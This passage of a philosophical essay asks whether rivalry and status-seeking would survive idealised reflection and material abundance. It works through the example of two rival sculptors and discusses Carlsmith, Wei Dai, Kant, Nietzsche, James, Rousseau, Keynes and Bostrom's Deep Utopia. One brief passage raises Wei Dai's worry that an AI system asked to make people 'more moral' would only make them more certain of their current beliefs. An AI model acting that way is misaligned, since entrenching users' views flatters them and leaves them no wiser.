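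Counting how many of its members' desires come true is also a flawed way to judge a community. Most people who hope to prove a famous theorem will fail. More desires would come true if they all hoped for something easier, but a generous friend wouldn't ask them to do that.

The argument from generosity is much stronger when the contestants aren't glad to compete. Ana and her sisters never chose to compete for their parents' attention, and the ones who lost went without something children need. In a town where everyone ranks everyone, people may likewise find themselves in contests they would rather avoid. Fredericks thinks wanting the last ration of grain to save a life is among the most justifiable exclusionary desires. If everyone's basic needs were met, she says, the remaining exclusionary desires would be for things people could live well without. Abundance would then remove the best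 justification for rivalry, but also much of the harm it does, and rivalry like the Sunday runners' hardly needs justifying.

Ana has been ashamed of wanting to beat Ben, perhaps because she thought it was unkind. If Ben is as glad of the contest as he seems, reflection might remove her shame without removing the wish to win. By Lewis's test, her values are what she wants to want, so winning could then become one of them.

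### Seeing oneself from outside

Carlsmith sometimes imagines a "ghost" version of himself that can leave his body, travel anywhere in space and time, and watch how events would have gone if something had been different. The ghost has unlimited patience, and other people's lives are vivid to it. If it told him not to do something, he would be inclined to listen.

Wei Dai asked Joe Carlsmith whether the ghost would inherit his desire for status, and how this would affect its thinking. Carlsmith replied that it would begin by valuing status as much as he does. But it is outside society, so it can't get status in the usual ways. It could imagine an audience of hypothetical peers, or try to raise the standing of the Carlsmith it left behind. He expects that it would gradually lose interest in this, because from its perspective Carlsmith is obviously just one creature among a great many.

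Many people have felt something like this on a mountain or at a funeral, and the feeling seems to correct a mistake. On the night before the announcement, Ana may feel as if the whole world were waiting to hear who had won. A ghost would know that the world isn't waiting, and would see Ben's evening as clearly as hers.

Wei Dai didn't find this very motivating. He saw no reason to imagine his idealised self in this way unless there was some fact about how he *ought* to idealise himself. Carlsmith had already said that the choice of procedure is ultimately up to the person, so he can't insist on this one. So Ben, who enjoys the rivalry, could choose to consult a ghost that stays in town and follows every prize.

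The ghost's circumstances also differ from Carlsmith's, and may explain its indifference better than its knowledge does. A ghost can't sculpt, and nobody will rank it as a sculptor. If it stops caring about rank, that may be because rank no longer applies to it.

From far enough away, Ana's daughter is also one child among billions. If distance is a good reason for Ana to care less about being the better sculptor, we need to know why it isn't an equally good reason to care less about her daughter. Carlsmith says the ghost would keep a certain kind of care for him, so he doesn't think distance ends every attachment. Perhaps distance weakens concern for rank more because people exaggerate rank's importance, whereas a mother can know that her daughter matters no more than other children and still love her just as much. But Ana might also love her rivalry while knowing that it matters only to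 her and Ben.

An impartial ghost would presumably have no preference about which rival won, but it might still care whether they competed, just as someone watching a tennis match without a favourite would be disappointed if both players stopped trying. Carlsmith adds that the ghost can consider his desire for status when it advises him. So a ghost that didn't care whether Ana won could still tell her to keep trying.

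### Whether reflection would be another contest

So far we have assumed that people who reflect are trying to find out what they really value. Wei Dai questions this in *Morality is Scary* (2021). He worries that many people who study how to align AI with human values imagine that everyone is rather like them, aware that they may be confused about morality and willing to correct their beliefs by reasoning. He thinks this describes only a small fraction of people, notably moral philosophers.

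He thinks a passage from Will Storr's book *The Status Game* describes most people more accurately. Storr calls morality a "virtue game", in which people gain standing by displaying the virtues that their group admires. They treat the group's rules as facts about the universe, but the rules vary widely. Among the Malagasy people of Madagascar, for example, it is taboo to eat a blind hen. Storr also mentions a study of 11,672 organ donations in the United States, of which only 31 were anonymous.

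This evidence is weaker than it looks. Many organ donors give to a relative, who would almost certainly know where the organ came from. The variety of moral rules suggests that people learn morality from those around them, but someone can learn a rule from their neighbours without trying to outrank them. Storr says that people who do good in private enjoy the approval of an imaginary audience. If that also counts as playing for status, it is hard to say what behaviour would count against his theory.

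Even so, if the theory is partly true, reflection might change what people compete over without ending their rivalry. If the town came to admire people who have outgrown competition, Ana might read the Stoics, withdraw from the prize, and be pleased that she did so a year before Ben. They would then be competing to be the less competitive person instead of the better sculptor, and still only one of them could win. More information might just give each of them better arguments. Wei Dai asks what will happen when everyone has AI advisers to help them play status games, including the one that moral philosophers play.

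He also imagines people asking an AI system to make them "more moral", by which they partly mean less doubtful about their present beliefs. A system that did exactly what they asked would make them more certain of those beliefs without making them wiser.

One commenter on the essay replied that nearly everyone's morality is based on something like a status game, and that philosophers merely belong to a group that awards status for different things. Wei Dai agreed. This slightly supports the dissolution argument, because a group that admires people for admitting mistakes can use the desire for status to encourage honest thought. But if people keep reflecting because they want status, that desire may be one of the last that reflection removes.

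The same commenter thinks that people already have values of their own, which are largely genetic and don't change, and that moral reasoning mostly determines which values they *pretend* to have. When Wei Dai asked why anyone should believe this, the commenter could offer only a few pointers, such as theories that explain behaviour as signalling. If the view is right, good reflection would remove the pretence, but the wish to outrank others might remain. Wei Dai also asked what the commenter's own utopia would contain, and the answer included high status of a kind that not everyone can have. The commenter had low confidence in this answer and hadn't allowed for anyone else's wishes. It is only one person's guess, but it is a candid one, since somebody who wanted to look virtuous would have left status out.

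Another commenter expects that people with access to a trustworthy AI system might gradually come to agree on promoting wellbeing, which this commenter considers objective. The commenter also believes that the boundaries between people are not deep, so Ana is no less continuous with Ben's future self than with her own. If Ana came to believe this, beating Ben would be like beating herself at chess, and few people gloat about that. It would be a real case of dissolution, but it depends on a contested view of personal identity. The commenter admitted that people might ask for fewer doubts instead, as Wei Dai feared. (Others suggested giving each person a world of their own, which would keep rivals apart without changing what they wanted.)

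A reviewer of the essay wished it had included a concrete scenario or simple model of how moral deliberation could go wrong. Without one, it is hard to say how likely Wei Dai's fear is. The fear still shows that we can't treat idealisation as a neutral test of rivalry unless we know the people being idealised aren't competing over the result.

### Which concerns these arguments reach

Abundance ends most rivalry that is only a means to goods we can make more of, so reflection is hardly needed there. The argument from origin is meant for concerns that began in scarcity, including concern for things people first wanted as a means and now want for their own sake. It succeeds when someone has the concern because of a belief that its history undermines. A miser who hoards because he expects to be poor can learn that he won't be, but one who simply loves money has no such belief to correct.

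Carlsmith's ghost has no occasion to compete, so we can learn little from it about what it would do if it had one. Its distance from the town is more useful for correcting Ana's exaggerated idea of how much the result matters. The arguments about joint satisfaction and generosity concern desires that by their content exclude other people. Goetz shows that such desires can't all be satisfied, but that doesn't make any one of them a mistake. Fredericks gives a good reason to stop wanting others to fail and to stop forcing people into contests they dislike, but not to give up a contest that everyone in it enjoys.

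Premise (3) is therefore plausible for Ana's dread of losing and for any pleasure she takes in Ben's bad luck, but much less plausible for her wish to be the better sculptor. She could reflect for years, lose the dread and the shame, and still be at work by six because Ben has finished something good.

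## Reasons to think rivalry is worth keeping

Defenders of rivalry want to claim that Ana, knowing all the relevant facts, would be glad to have Ben as a rival and would refuse an offer to make her stop minding what he does. This is a stronger defence than saying that the wish for rivalry survives reflection, since a wish can survive reflection simply because nothing dislodges it.

The reasons for keeping rivalry differ in strength. Suppose Ana, a sculptor, competes with Ben. The rivalry may be useful only because it gets her to work by six, in which case anything else that does so would serve as well. Or she may enjoy something that requires a rival, as tennis requires an opponent. Or competing with him may be good in itself, so that she would lose something by stopping even if her sculptures, and her pleasure in making them, stayed the same. A future without rivalry could easily give her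 another reason to get to work by six, but it could not give her an activity that requires a rival.

### Talents that need opposition

In *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784), Kant argues that history can have a direction even though people share no common plan, because they develop their abilities by resisting one another. People want to live in society, but each also wants everything to go his own way and expects others to resist him, since he knows he would resist them. Kant calls this "unsocial sociability". The resistance overcomes people's laziness, and vanity, greed and the love of power drive them to win a rank among people they cannot stand but cannot leave.

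Kant thinks that people living in perfect harmony would be like the shepherds of Arcadia, contented, affectionate and as mild as their sheep, but their talents would stay hidden for ever. He therefore thanks nature for "heartless competitive vanity". He also compares people who live under a common law to trees in a forest, which grow straight because each has to grow upwards to reach light and air that its neighbours would otherwise take. A tree that stands alone puts out branches at random and grows crooked.

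This makes rivalry a means, a word Kant uses himself. He doesn't find rivalry attractive, and he thinks the vices do good only where law limits them. He also thinks war eventually drives states into a league that they could have reached through reason at the start, "with far less sad experience". Perhaps Ana could likewise develop her talent without a rival if she had good teachers, unlimited bronze and all the time she wanted. Allport's theory that an unfinished skill supplies its own motive suggests that she could.

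Kant gives no evidence that she couldn't. According to *Kant's Fourth Proposition* (2009), a chapter on this argument, Kant's essay presents an "idea" in his technical sense, a concept that reason supplies to guide inquiry. His example of the shepherds is therefore not an empirical finding about how shepherds live.

Still, someone who sides with Kant could point out that knowing a talent is worth developing doesn't make anyone less lazy, and that abundance removes the other common cure for laziness, the need to earn a living. Humanity also can't give up rivalry once its culture is complete. Kant found it strange that earlier generations should labour on a building that only the last would live in, but the ability to sculpt can't be handed down like a building. Ana has to learn it from the beginning, however much other people already know.

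So Ana probably needs something to push her, though a friend who came round every Friday to look at the week's work might be enough. If competing with Ben makes her work harder than any friend would, she has a good reason to keep him as a rival. But that reason depends on her temperament, and other sculptors may do their worst work when they are worrying about a rival.

The forest is also a less cheerful example than Kant makes it, because he doesn't mention that a tree that falls behind in the race for light often dies in the shade. It isn't obvious that the winners are better trees either, since a carpenter wants their straight trunks but children would rather climb a crooked tree that grew in an open field.

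### Strife that spurs people on

In his early essay "Homer's Contest", Nietzsche thinks the Greeks found a good use for envy. He starts with the poet Hesiod, who describes two goddesses named Eris, or Strife. One brings war and feuds. The other spurs a poor man to sow his field when he sees a rich neighbour, and makes potters envy potters. Modern scholars thought the line about envy must belong with the first goddess. Nietzsche replies that Aristotle saw no difficulty in applying it to the second, because the Greeks regarded envy as the gift of a kindly god when it goaded people to compete rather than fight to the death.

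Nietzsche's examples are mostly famous men. Themistocles couldn't sleep for thinking of the honours of Miltiades, the general who won at Marathon. Plato wrote myths, dramatic scenes and speeches partly to show that he could beat the sophists, dramatists and orators at their own work. The Ephesians banished a man called Hermodorus, saying that nobody among them should be the best, and that anyone who was should be the best somewhere else. Nietzsche thinks they did this to keep the contest going, because the Greeks wanted "a second genius" as protection against the first.

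The two kinds of strife are easy to tell apart in Ana's case. When Ben finishes something good, the good Eris makes her want to get to work herself, while the bad Eris makes her want to destroy what he made. Reflection might well remove the second impulse and leave the first.

The essay again treats rivalry as a means, this time to making great things. Rivalry may be more than that for some works. Much of what Plato wrote answered his competitors, so without them he would have written different dialogues, though perhaps equally good ones.

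Nietzsche makes a bolder claim, that the contest keeps people from becoming savage. His example is Miltiades, who had no equal left to compete with after Marathon. Miltiades used public money and his own good name to pursue an old private quarrel, entered a temple that was closed to men, injured himself jumping back over the wall, and died in disgrace. Nietzsche thinks Athens and Sparta ruined themselves in much the same way once each had defeated everyone else. If he is right, people need rivals in order to behave decently, at least if they are very ambitious. But a simpler explanation is that Miltiades had an army and nobody could stop him. Courts and elections can restrain a general even if nobody wants to be a better one. And Ana would have no such power to misuse if she were alone at the top of her profession.

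The losers hardly appear in any of this. In "The Greek State", a companion piece, Nietzsche claims that a person has dignity only as a tool of genius, and no rights simply as a human being. A reader who accepts that can forget about the potters who envied their neighbours for forty years and never improved. Everyone else has to count them. Banishment, oddly, makes the *winner* pay, since Hermodorus lost his home for being too good. A town that was determined to keep its sculpture contest lively might one day have to send Ana away. (Horse racing has a gentler method, which is to make the fastest horses carry extra weight.)

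Rivalry with the dead harms nobody. Wilson (2005), in *Nietzsche's Early Political Thinking*, argues that the central point of "Homer's Contest" is a struggle between geniuses across the ages. In Nietzsche's view, for example, Xenophanes attacked Homer because he wanted to take the dead poet's place. Ana could likewise try to outdo a sculptor who died four hundred years ago. He would never know that he had lost, and she could compete with him in any future, however much room it gave her. But he could never respond with something better, as Ben can next spring.

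Nietzsche's best-known picture of life without strife comes from a later book, *Thus Spoke Zarathustra*. The "last men" no longer become rich or poor, because both are too much trouble. They still quarrel, but they soon reconcile to protect their digestion, and they say that they have invented happiness. They are hard to like, but what they lack is strong desire rather than rivalry. Squabbling over a seat in the sun wouldn't stop them from being last men, and a mathematician who spends thirty years alone on one proof isn't one, even though she has no rival. A value-diverse future would also be nearly the opposite of their world, because the last men all want the same things.

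### Zest and danger

The American psychologist and philosopher William James felt a similar disgust after a happy week at Chautauqua, a lakeside summer assembly. Thousands of people lived there in an orderly town in the forest, with a college and the means to satisfy nearly every want. In a lecture published in *Talks to Teachers on Psychology* (1899), James recalls thinking as he left, "This order is too tame." He missed intensity, danger and the sight of people straining to their limits, and wrote that "the moment the fruits are being merely eaten, things become ignoble."

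James soon changed his mind. From the train near Buffalo he saw a man working on the edge of a very tall iron building, and realised that he had been looking at life like a spectator who wants a show. Courage was all around him, in mines and cattle yards and on freight trains. But Walter Wyckoff, a writer who had joined a gang of unskilled labourers at West Point, reported that their lives were "hard, barren, hopeless", so James decided that hardship alone could not make a life significant. He concludes that a life is significant when someone pursues an ideal with courage and endurance. He thinks this can happen anywhere, even at Chautauqua, and that a new distribution of wealth would make no great difference.

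A significant life may require struggle of this kind, but it doesn't require rivalry. The man on the building could have fallen, but he wasn't racing anyone to finish it. Chautauqua did have contests, since James mentions the players on its ball field, but they evidently did nothing to relieve the flatness.

In *The Moral Equivalent of War*, James (1910) looked for a struggle that could replace war, the worst kind of rivalry. He was a pacifist who thought other pacifists had failed to understand what people get from war. He held that the martial virtues, such as fearlessness, discipline and contempt for softness, are "absolute and permanent human goods", even though people first acquired them by fighting. On this view, a value's origin in conflict does not count against it. But James wanted to preserve these virtues without a human enemy, so he proposed that every young person serve for some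 years in an "army enlisted against Nature", working in coal mines, on fishing boats in December, or washing dishes.

In his plan, James treated rivalry between nations as a means that people can replace. He did not object to hardship itself, but thought people should be indignant that, by accident of birth, some had nothing else while others had none. The conscription he proposed would spread hardship more evenly.

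*A Call to Arms?*, a paper on the essay, complains that James leaves open what sort of unity people could have without a threat, and whether the health of the state is worth seeking in the first place. Abundance raises a more basic problem. James replaces the enemy with a set of jobs that somebody has to do, and if machines did them, his conscripts would be washing clean plates. Rivalry doesn't have this problem. However rich the town becomes, it is really difficult for Ana to surpass Ben, because he is good and he is trying to surpass her. So abundance might make rivalry more valuable as a source of zest, even though it removes many of the reasons people have had for it. (Games might do the same job without any serious rivalry.)

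### Counting in other people's eyes

Ana may also want recognition from Ben, which a difficult block of stone couldn't give her. Rousseau distinguished two kinds of self-love. *Amour de soi* is a creature's concern for its own preservation, without comparison to anyone else. *Amour-propre* is the desire to count for something in other people's eyes. Neuhouser (2008), in *Rousseau's theodicy of self-love*, describes it as a drive for recognition, which includes esteem, approval and love. A review of the book, also titled *Rousseau's Theodicy of Self-Love*, explains that Rousseau called it a relative sentiment because the standing people seek is relative to other people's and consists in what those people think. Someone whose *amour de soi* is satisfied by a sound roof may still, out of *amour-propre*, want a house that compares well with the neighbours' house and want the neighbours to notice.

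Neuhouser, like the Rousseau scholar Nicholas Dent before him, thinks *amour-propre* does its damage when it becomes "enflamed", though readers once took it to be plain vanity. It becomes enflamed when people can't get the recognition they need, or get it in the wrong way. They may then try to dominate others, care more about seeming worthy than about being so, or give up their freedom for status. Neuhouser still thinks it would be a mistake to eliminate the drive, warning that people would lose "countless irreplaceable goods, such as love, friendship, and affirmation from others" (quoted in 修行会's blog post *avoiding the extirpation of amour proper*, 2022).

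On this account, love and friendship require *amour-propre*, but that doesn't show that they require rivalry. Everyone in a town can respect everyone else. Even the wish to come first with somebody needn't make people rivals, since a hundred people in fifty happy couples can all come first with their partners.

According to the review, Neuhouser regards equal respect as crucial but not sufficient. If it were sufficient, Ana's wish to be the best would look like a symptom, something a middle sister learns to want when her parents notice only the winner. Some interpreters of Rousseau think *amour-propre* becomes dangerous mainly when people want to be above others. Neuhouser doesn't go that far, and thinks a healthy society might have institutions in which people can try to win recognition as the best at something. He and Rousseau both credit this ambition with many of humanity's greatest accomplishments.

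Those accomplishments make the ambition useful as a means, but as with Kant's vanity, we can ask whether something kinder would produce them too. Ana has a better reason to want recognition from a rival in particular, which is that she can believe it. She learns very little when her mother praises a bronze, but Ben would much rather have found a fault in it, so she can trust him when he walks round it twice and admits that he couldn't have made it. An honest critic might come close, but a critic hasn't spent ten years trying to do the same thing, so a rival may be nearly indispensable for this one kind of recognition.

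*Rousseau and the Minimal Self*, a conference paper, accepts that *amour-propre* has a good side but cautions that the good form doesn't cancel the bad. A single contest can produce both, one in the winner and the other in the losers, as may have happened with Ana and her sisters. If Neuhouser is right about what inflames *amour-propre*, contests are safest among people who already have enough respect and affection and won't lose either by coming second.

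### Conflict without end

In *Justice Is Conflict*, Hampshire (1996) defends conflict without appealing to its benefits. Plato thought justice was a harmony that reason imposes on a person's desires and on the classes of a city. Hampshire answers that no such harmony will ever exist in a person or a city, and that conflict isn't "the sign of a vice, or a defect, or a malfunctioning".

Hampshire argues that people's memories attach them to particular persons, places, languages and rituals, and that these loyalties compete. Isaiah Berlin had argued that there are many incompatible conceptions of the good, and Hampshire adds that most of the influential ones are defined by what they reject, as when some monks rejected the splendour of the church. He also sees reflection as a kind of dispute. In his account, children watch adults contradict one another and learn to have the same arguments silently,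 so thinking a matter through means hearing both sides in one's head.

If that is how reflection works, we shouldn't assume it will make Ana agree with Ben, or even resolve her own conflict. She wants to beat him and wishes she didn't. On Hampshire's view, she could think about this for years and still have both desires, without having made any mistake. Hampshire admires singers who combine complete control with complete spontaneity without weakening either, although he doubts that people can live like that for long.

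But something can be normal without being good. Hampshire does call the divisions between human cultures desirable as well as unavoidable, but he seems to enjoy them for their variety. He is glad that Chinese composers don't write like Beethoven, and he admires the historian Herodotus for delighting in different ways of life. Conflict comes with this variety, so people who value the variety should put up with the conflict. Hampshire gives them no reason, however, to want the conflict if they could have the variety without it. His argument also applies better to people with opposed ideals than to Ana and Ben, who agree about what good sculpture is and both want first place.

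Hampshire expects that in politics he and his allies will "often be on the losing side", and he is prepared to accept this if the procedure was fair and the winning policy isn't overwhelmingly evil. He thinks it essential that both sides get a hearing. He observes that people have always felt a difference between dying in a duel, as Pushkin did, and dying in a pub brawl, as Marlowe did.

Pushkin still died, however. A fair jury can make Ben's defeat easier to respect, but he still doesn't get the prize, and fairness offers little comfort to a sculptor who loses every year. Mark Lilla, who had reviewed Hampshire's book on the subject, wrote in an exchange of letters with Hampshire that the book left out the passions behind the most destructive conflicts and the need to temper them. That complaint seems fair, because an honest jury would not be enough if Ben came to hate Ana.

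### Whether Ana and Ben would choose each other

James asks whether Americans would vote to erase their Civil War and put a peaceful transition in its place. He thinks hardly anyone would, because the memory of it has become sacred to them. He also thinks nobody would vote to start another civil war to gain another such memory. Ana may feel the same way about her ten years of rivalry with Ben. She did her best work in them and wouldn't want them erased, but they also made her the person who is now judging them, so her answer is poor evidence that such a rivalry is worth starting. A vote on the Civil War would also leave out the people killed in it.

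It would be fairer to ask before the rivalry begins. Suppose that a young Ana and a young Ben know everything it will do to them except who will win. We can put some invented numbers on what is at stake. Say that having a rival improves a sculptor's work by an amount worth 2, that winning is worth another 3, and that losing costs 5. For someone who wins with probability *p*, the expected gain is

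2 + 3*p* − 5(1 − *p*) = 8*p* − 3

The expected gain from competing is positive only if *p*, the chance of winning, is above 3/8. Ana and Ben are evenly matched, so each can expect to gain 1. Clara, a weaker sculptor who would beat Ben one time in ten, can expect to lose 2.2 by competing with him. If the town admires the rivalry between Ana and Ben so much that every sculptor has to compete, Clara bears a loss for the sake of a good that mostly goes to them.

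Now suppose that abundance and a secure place in the town's affections reduce the harm of losing from 5 to 2. The expected gain becomes 5*p*, and even Clara comes out slightly ahead. The case for rivalry may therefore be stronger in a world of plenty than today, provided losers there keep everything they need. This still depends on the assumption that a rival improves everyone's work, and Clara may be one of the people who work better in peace, so she should be free to stay out.

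Ben would probably choose Ana at once, because he enjoys the contest. Only her years of shame about it might make him hesitate, and he may not know about that.

Ana would have to think harder. If she learned that a good teacher could have got the same work out of her, she might prefer the teacher, in which case she valued the rivalry with Ben only because it made her work. If she would still rather have had Ben, that would be some evidence that she values the rivalry for its own sake, although she might miss Ben himself, who understands her work and can't help caring how it turns out. None of the arguments above proves that competing is good in itself, and it is hard to imagine what such a proof would look like. But on the view that a person's idealised attitudes determine what is good for her, Ana wouldn't need one. If she still wanted the rivalry for its own sake when fully informed, it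 would be good for her, and step (4), that rivalry would not survive idealisation, would be false in her case.

She would surely not choose the contest with her sisters again, even if she might never have taken on Ben without it.

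## What people would still care about if no effort were needed

Even if Ana's wish to compete with Ben survived reflection, a future might have no room for it, or might offer her something with the same name that felt quite different. According to premise (5), a future is poorer only if it lacks something that would survive idealisation. To apply that premise, we need some idea of what people would do in a world that didn't need them to do anything, and of whether they would recognise it as what they care about now.

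### Keynes's worry

The economist John Maynard Keynes wrote *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930) when most people around him were pessimistic about growth. He thought they were mistaking the strains of growth for signs of decline. He predicted that within a century people in the more advanced countries would live four to eight times as well, which requires growth of only 1.4% to 2.1% a year. He expected this to end the struggle for subsistence.

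Keynes knew that this wouldn't satisfy every desire. People have some needs whatever their neighbours own, but they feel others only when satisfying them puts them above their neighbours. He thought the second kind might be insatiable, much as Hirsch later argued, but said little more about it. He did expect people to see one competitive passion, the love of money, as a rather disgusting illness once society no longer relied on it to build up capital. That is close to premise (3), although Keynes offers it as a hope, without evidence.

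Keynes worried about ordinary people with nothing to do. He thought nature had fitted their impulses and instincts to solving the economic problem, so solving it would take away their traditional purpose. They might have to drop the habits of countless generations within a few decades, and he wondered whether to expect a general "nervous breakdown". He saw the rich of his day as an advance party for this future, and thought most of those who had an income but no duties or ties had failed badly. He expected others to do better with practice. In the meantime, they could share out the remaining work in three-hour shifts, which he thought would satisfy most people's need for something to do.

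In the Clearer Thinking interview, Bostrom guesses that people now work perhaps 25% less than in Keynes's time. They have used most of the gains to consume more, much of it in trying to outdo one another. So rich countries have hardly tried the life that Keynes feared. His remedy of three-hour shifts assumes that some useful work remains to share. If machines did all of it better, people on those shifts would be doing unnecessary work, like James's conscripts with their clean plates.

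### When leisure loses its point

*Deep Utopia* describes a series of imagined utopias, each with fewer constraints than the one before. The first has better laws and customs. In a post-scarcity utopia everyone has plenty, and in a post-work utopia machines do all the jobs. People in a post-work utopia still have to do some things for their own benefit. In a Times of Israel blog post about the book, Smith points out that Bill Gates doesn't have to work but does have to brush his teeth. In a post-instrumental utopia people don't have to do even that. In the last kind, a "plastic" utopia, people could also alter their bodies, feelings and desires with a thought or a pill, as Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive* explains.

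Ana has her own workshop from the second stage onwards. At the third, nobody needs to pay a person to make statues. At the fourth, a machine could cast a better bronze than hers, or give her Ben's skill while she slept. At the last, she could easily stop minding about Ben. She has long wished to stop, and once it was easy she would have to decide whether she meant it.

The ability to choose one's desires would also make the survival of a desire less informative. In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, a character called Peer gives himself arbitrary passions, such as one for making table legs on a lathe. He sincerely loves the work, but only because he arranged to. If Ana's descendants still longed to beat their rivals, we would want to know whether they had thought about that desire or had just left it unchanged.

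In a 2024 review of Bostrom's book, Matthew Hammerton explains its distinction between shallow and deep redundancy. Shallow redundancy occurs when machines take people's jobs. Bostrom thinks a society could deal with this by teaching people to make good use of leisure, through art, sport, conversation, nature and food. In deep redundancy, leisure loses its point as well. Bostrom argues that many pastimes people think they value for their own sake are partly means to something else.

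Shopping is a mild example. Ana spends an afternoon looking for a coat. If a system that knows her taste can find one she will like better, going herself only gets her a slightly worse coat. She may still go because she enjoys the shops or the company of a friend, but then the coat isn't her main reason for going.

People have more to lose with exercise. Hammerton mentions nanobots that would condition people's bodies while they slept. Someone who loves running could still run, but her heart would no longer give her a reason to go out in bad weather. Some runners would discover that they had loved being fit rather than running, and would stop. The same doubt applies to Ana's early mornings. Bostrom compares practical needs to the exoskeleton that holds an insect's soft parts in shape, and asks what would happen to people without those needs.

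Parenting is the hardest case. Arena Magazine describes an AI nanny that is responsive, stimulating and even flawed in the right ways. If a child does better with the nanny, each hour her parents look after her themselves does her some harm. Still, parents today don't have to hand a child over to any neighbour who would raise her slightly better, and it isn't clear why a machine should change that. The child may also want her parents in particular, and the nanny can't satisfy that. But if the nanny had raised her from birth, she might want the nanny instead, so whether children needed their parents would depend partly on whether the parents had already let the nanny take over.

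### Bostrom's five supports

Bostrom thinks life in such a world could still be very good. The Independent describes his answer to the loss of purpose as "five rings of defence", and the book builds them up from the simplest:

- *Hedonic valence* is how good an experience feels. In the interview, Bostrom calls this intellectually trite, but thinks it might be the most important item of all.
- *Experience texture* is what the experience is like apart from the pleasure. Ana could take delight in understanding a great bronze, instead of feeling a delight that was about nothing.
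- *Autotelic activity* is activity that people do for its own sake, such as sketching.
- *Artificial purpose* comes from a goal that people adopt so that they can pursue it. A golfer's goal has to include limits on the means, since she could otherwise carry the ball to each hole.
- *Sociocultural entanglement* covers the purposes that people get from one another and from shared traditions.

The first two supports don't require a rival, or even another person, though the others leave room for one. The fifth is the most interesting here because it offers purposes that people don't have to invent for themselves. In Bostrom's example, A wants B's preferences satisfied, and B wants A to do a certain thing personally, so A can't hand the task to a machine. The interviewer adds that a couple might feel let down by a wedding speech that a friend had got from an AI system, however good it was. Traditions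 can work the same way, since robots performing a family's rituals wouldn't keep the tradition going.

Scott Alexander finds part of this gimmicky. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of *Deep Utopia*, he imagines one person pledging to be sad unless another climbs Everest, so that reaching the top makes a difference. He thinks a sporting event that a whole community cares about would be a more natural case. The pledge seems wrong because the first person doesn't care about the climb and wants it only to give the climber something to do. A daughter who asks her mother to come and watch her swim does so because she wants her there, not as a favour to her mother.

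Rivalry fits this pattern rather well. Ben wants Ana to try to beat him, and a machine that made better sculpture couldn't take her place, because he doesn't want to beat a machine. So even if nobody needed Ana's bronzes, Ben would still need her as an opponent. Rivalry may be one of the more reliable things that could make her hard to replace, provided he still cared about beating her.

Hammerton's more general complaint is that Bostrom argues rich experiences might make up for a loss of meaning but doesn't say how to weigh one against the other, so readers can't tell whether the exchange is a good one. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life requires producing something of value, which redundant people couldn't do. Bostrom asks why loving and appreciating what is good isn't enough, since utopia would give people more opportunity for that than they have now. Hammerton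 thinks Bostrom makes this view plausible but doesn't show that it is better than Metz's.

Bostrom also expects people to notice "quiet" values that are hard to see today. Urgent needs may hide reasons to honour one's ancestors or to give one's life a beautiful shape, just as the sun hides the stars during the day. He may be right that people would care more about these things if nothing urgent remained. Ana could accept this and still ask what had happened to the things she cared about before.

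### Three tests of retention

We can ask three questions about a concern that someone has now and a concern that they, or their descendants, might have in a post-instrumental world:

1. Do they value the same object, described fully enough to include who does the thing and how?
2. Does it play the same part in their life?
3. Do they value it for the same reason?

A retired doctor who still reads the medical journals passes the first test but fails the second, because no patient's treatment depends on her reading any more. She also fails the third if she now reads out of curiosity. The table applies the tests to four concerns.

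| Concern | Same object | Same part in a life | Same reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | Yes, if the aim includes doing it oneself | Perhaps a larger part | Yes, if it was the difficulty; no, if it was the usefulness |
| Generosity | For gifts of time and attention, but not of goods | Probably a smaller part | Yes, if the reason was care for the other person |
| Being needed | Only where others want this particular person | Much smaller for most people | Partly |
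| Winning | Yes | The standing remains, but not the income | Yes, if winning was an end in itself |

Ana wants good bronzes to exist, which a machine can achieve better than she can. She also wants to have made some, and a machine can't do that for her. Her case differs from that of a medical researcher Yudkowsky imagines, who has worked on a cure for cancer for twenty years when an alien offers her one for thirty dollars. He thinks she should obviously take it. Above all, she wanted people to stop dying of cancer. In a world with the cure they do, so by premise (5) that world lacks nothing in this respect. If she also loved the research, that is a separate concern, which the alien has made much harder to satisfy.

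So failing a test isn't always a loss. Generosity fails mostly because other people no longer go short, which a generous person can hardly regret. Ana could still give Ben her time, but if nobody else needed it she would be giving up very little, and people admire a generous act partly for the sacrifice it involves.

Being needed does worst in the table, and people would probably give up part of the wish for it if they reflected on it. A father would be embarrassed to notice himself wishing that his son would stay helpless so that the boy would go on needing him. He would have less reason to be embarrassed by the hope that his grown-up son still wants to see him. He could still have that hope in a world without needs, though it would be less secure than being needed, because a son who depends on his father for food will come to dinner whether or not he likes him.

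The wish to win passes the tests surprisingly well. A machine can't put Ana ahead of Ben by making a bronze for her, and its own better bronze needn't trouble her any more than chess computers have troubled chess players. If she wanted to win for its own sake, she can still want that. This is a problem for the dissolution argument, because it suggests that the end of need most threatens some of our more admirable concerns, while the wish to be first could survive. That wish might even take up too much of people's lives if it spread into the hours they used to spend on work and other people's needs.

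### Games as chosen scarcity

In a world of plenty, people could still achieve things by making them hard on purpose. The philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". In his longer definition, players aim at an outcome that one can describe without mentioning the game, such as a ball being in a hole. They use only the means the rules allow, and the rules forbid more efficient means in favour of less efficient ones. The players accept the rules just because the rules make the activity possible.

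A game therefore involves scarcity that its players choose. There are many ways to get a ball into a hole, but golfers agree to use very few of them. Competitive games usually add a second scarcity, since the rules allow only one winner. Abundance removes neither, so premise (1) doesn't cover rivals in such games unless they are playing for money.

The last part of the definition excludes some activities that look like games. Golfers don't wish they could use their hands, and a mountain climber would refuse a lift in a helicopter, according to an article in the New Statesman (2019). By this definition, Ana is playing a game if she carves by hand because machine work is too easy, but not if she does it to get a surface that only a hand can produce, since she is then using the most efficient means to what she wants.

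Suits set out this account in *The Grasshopper* (1978), a dialogue whose hero is the idle insect from Aesop's fable. The Grasshopper argues that in a utopia where every other aim was satisfied without effort, people would have nothing left to do but play games. Anyone there who wanted a house could have one at once, so building one would mean taking on an unnecessary obstacle.

Near the end, the Grasshopper has a less happy vision. Some utopians decide that their lives are not worth living if those lives are only games. They persuade themselves that houses built by hand are more valuable than houses made by computers, and that scientific problems solved long ago need solving again. Eventually they ban the computers. These people still have the object of their old concern, building houses, and it plays a large part in their lives. But they have lost their old reason for doing it, and they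 miss that reason so badly that they come to believe something false to get it back.

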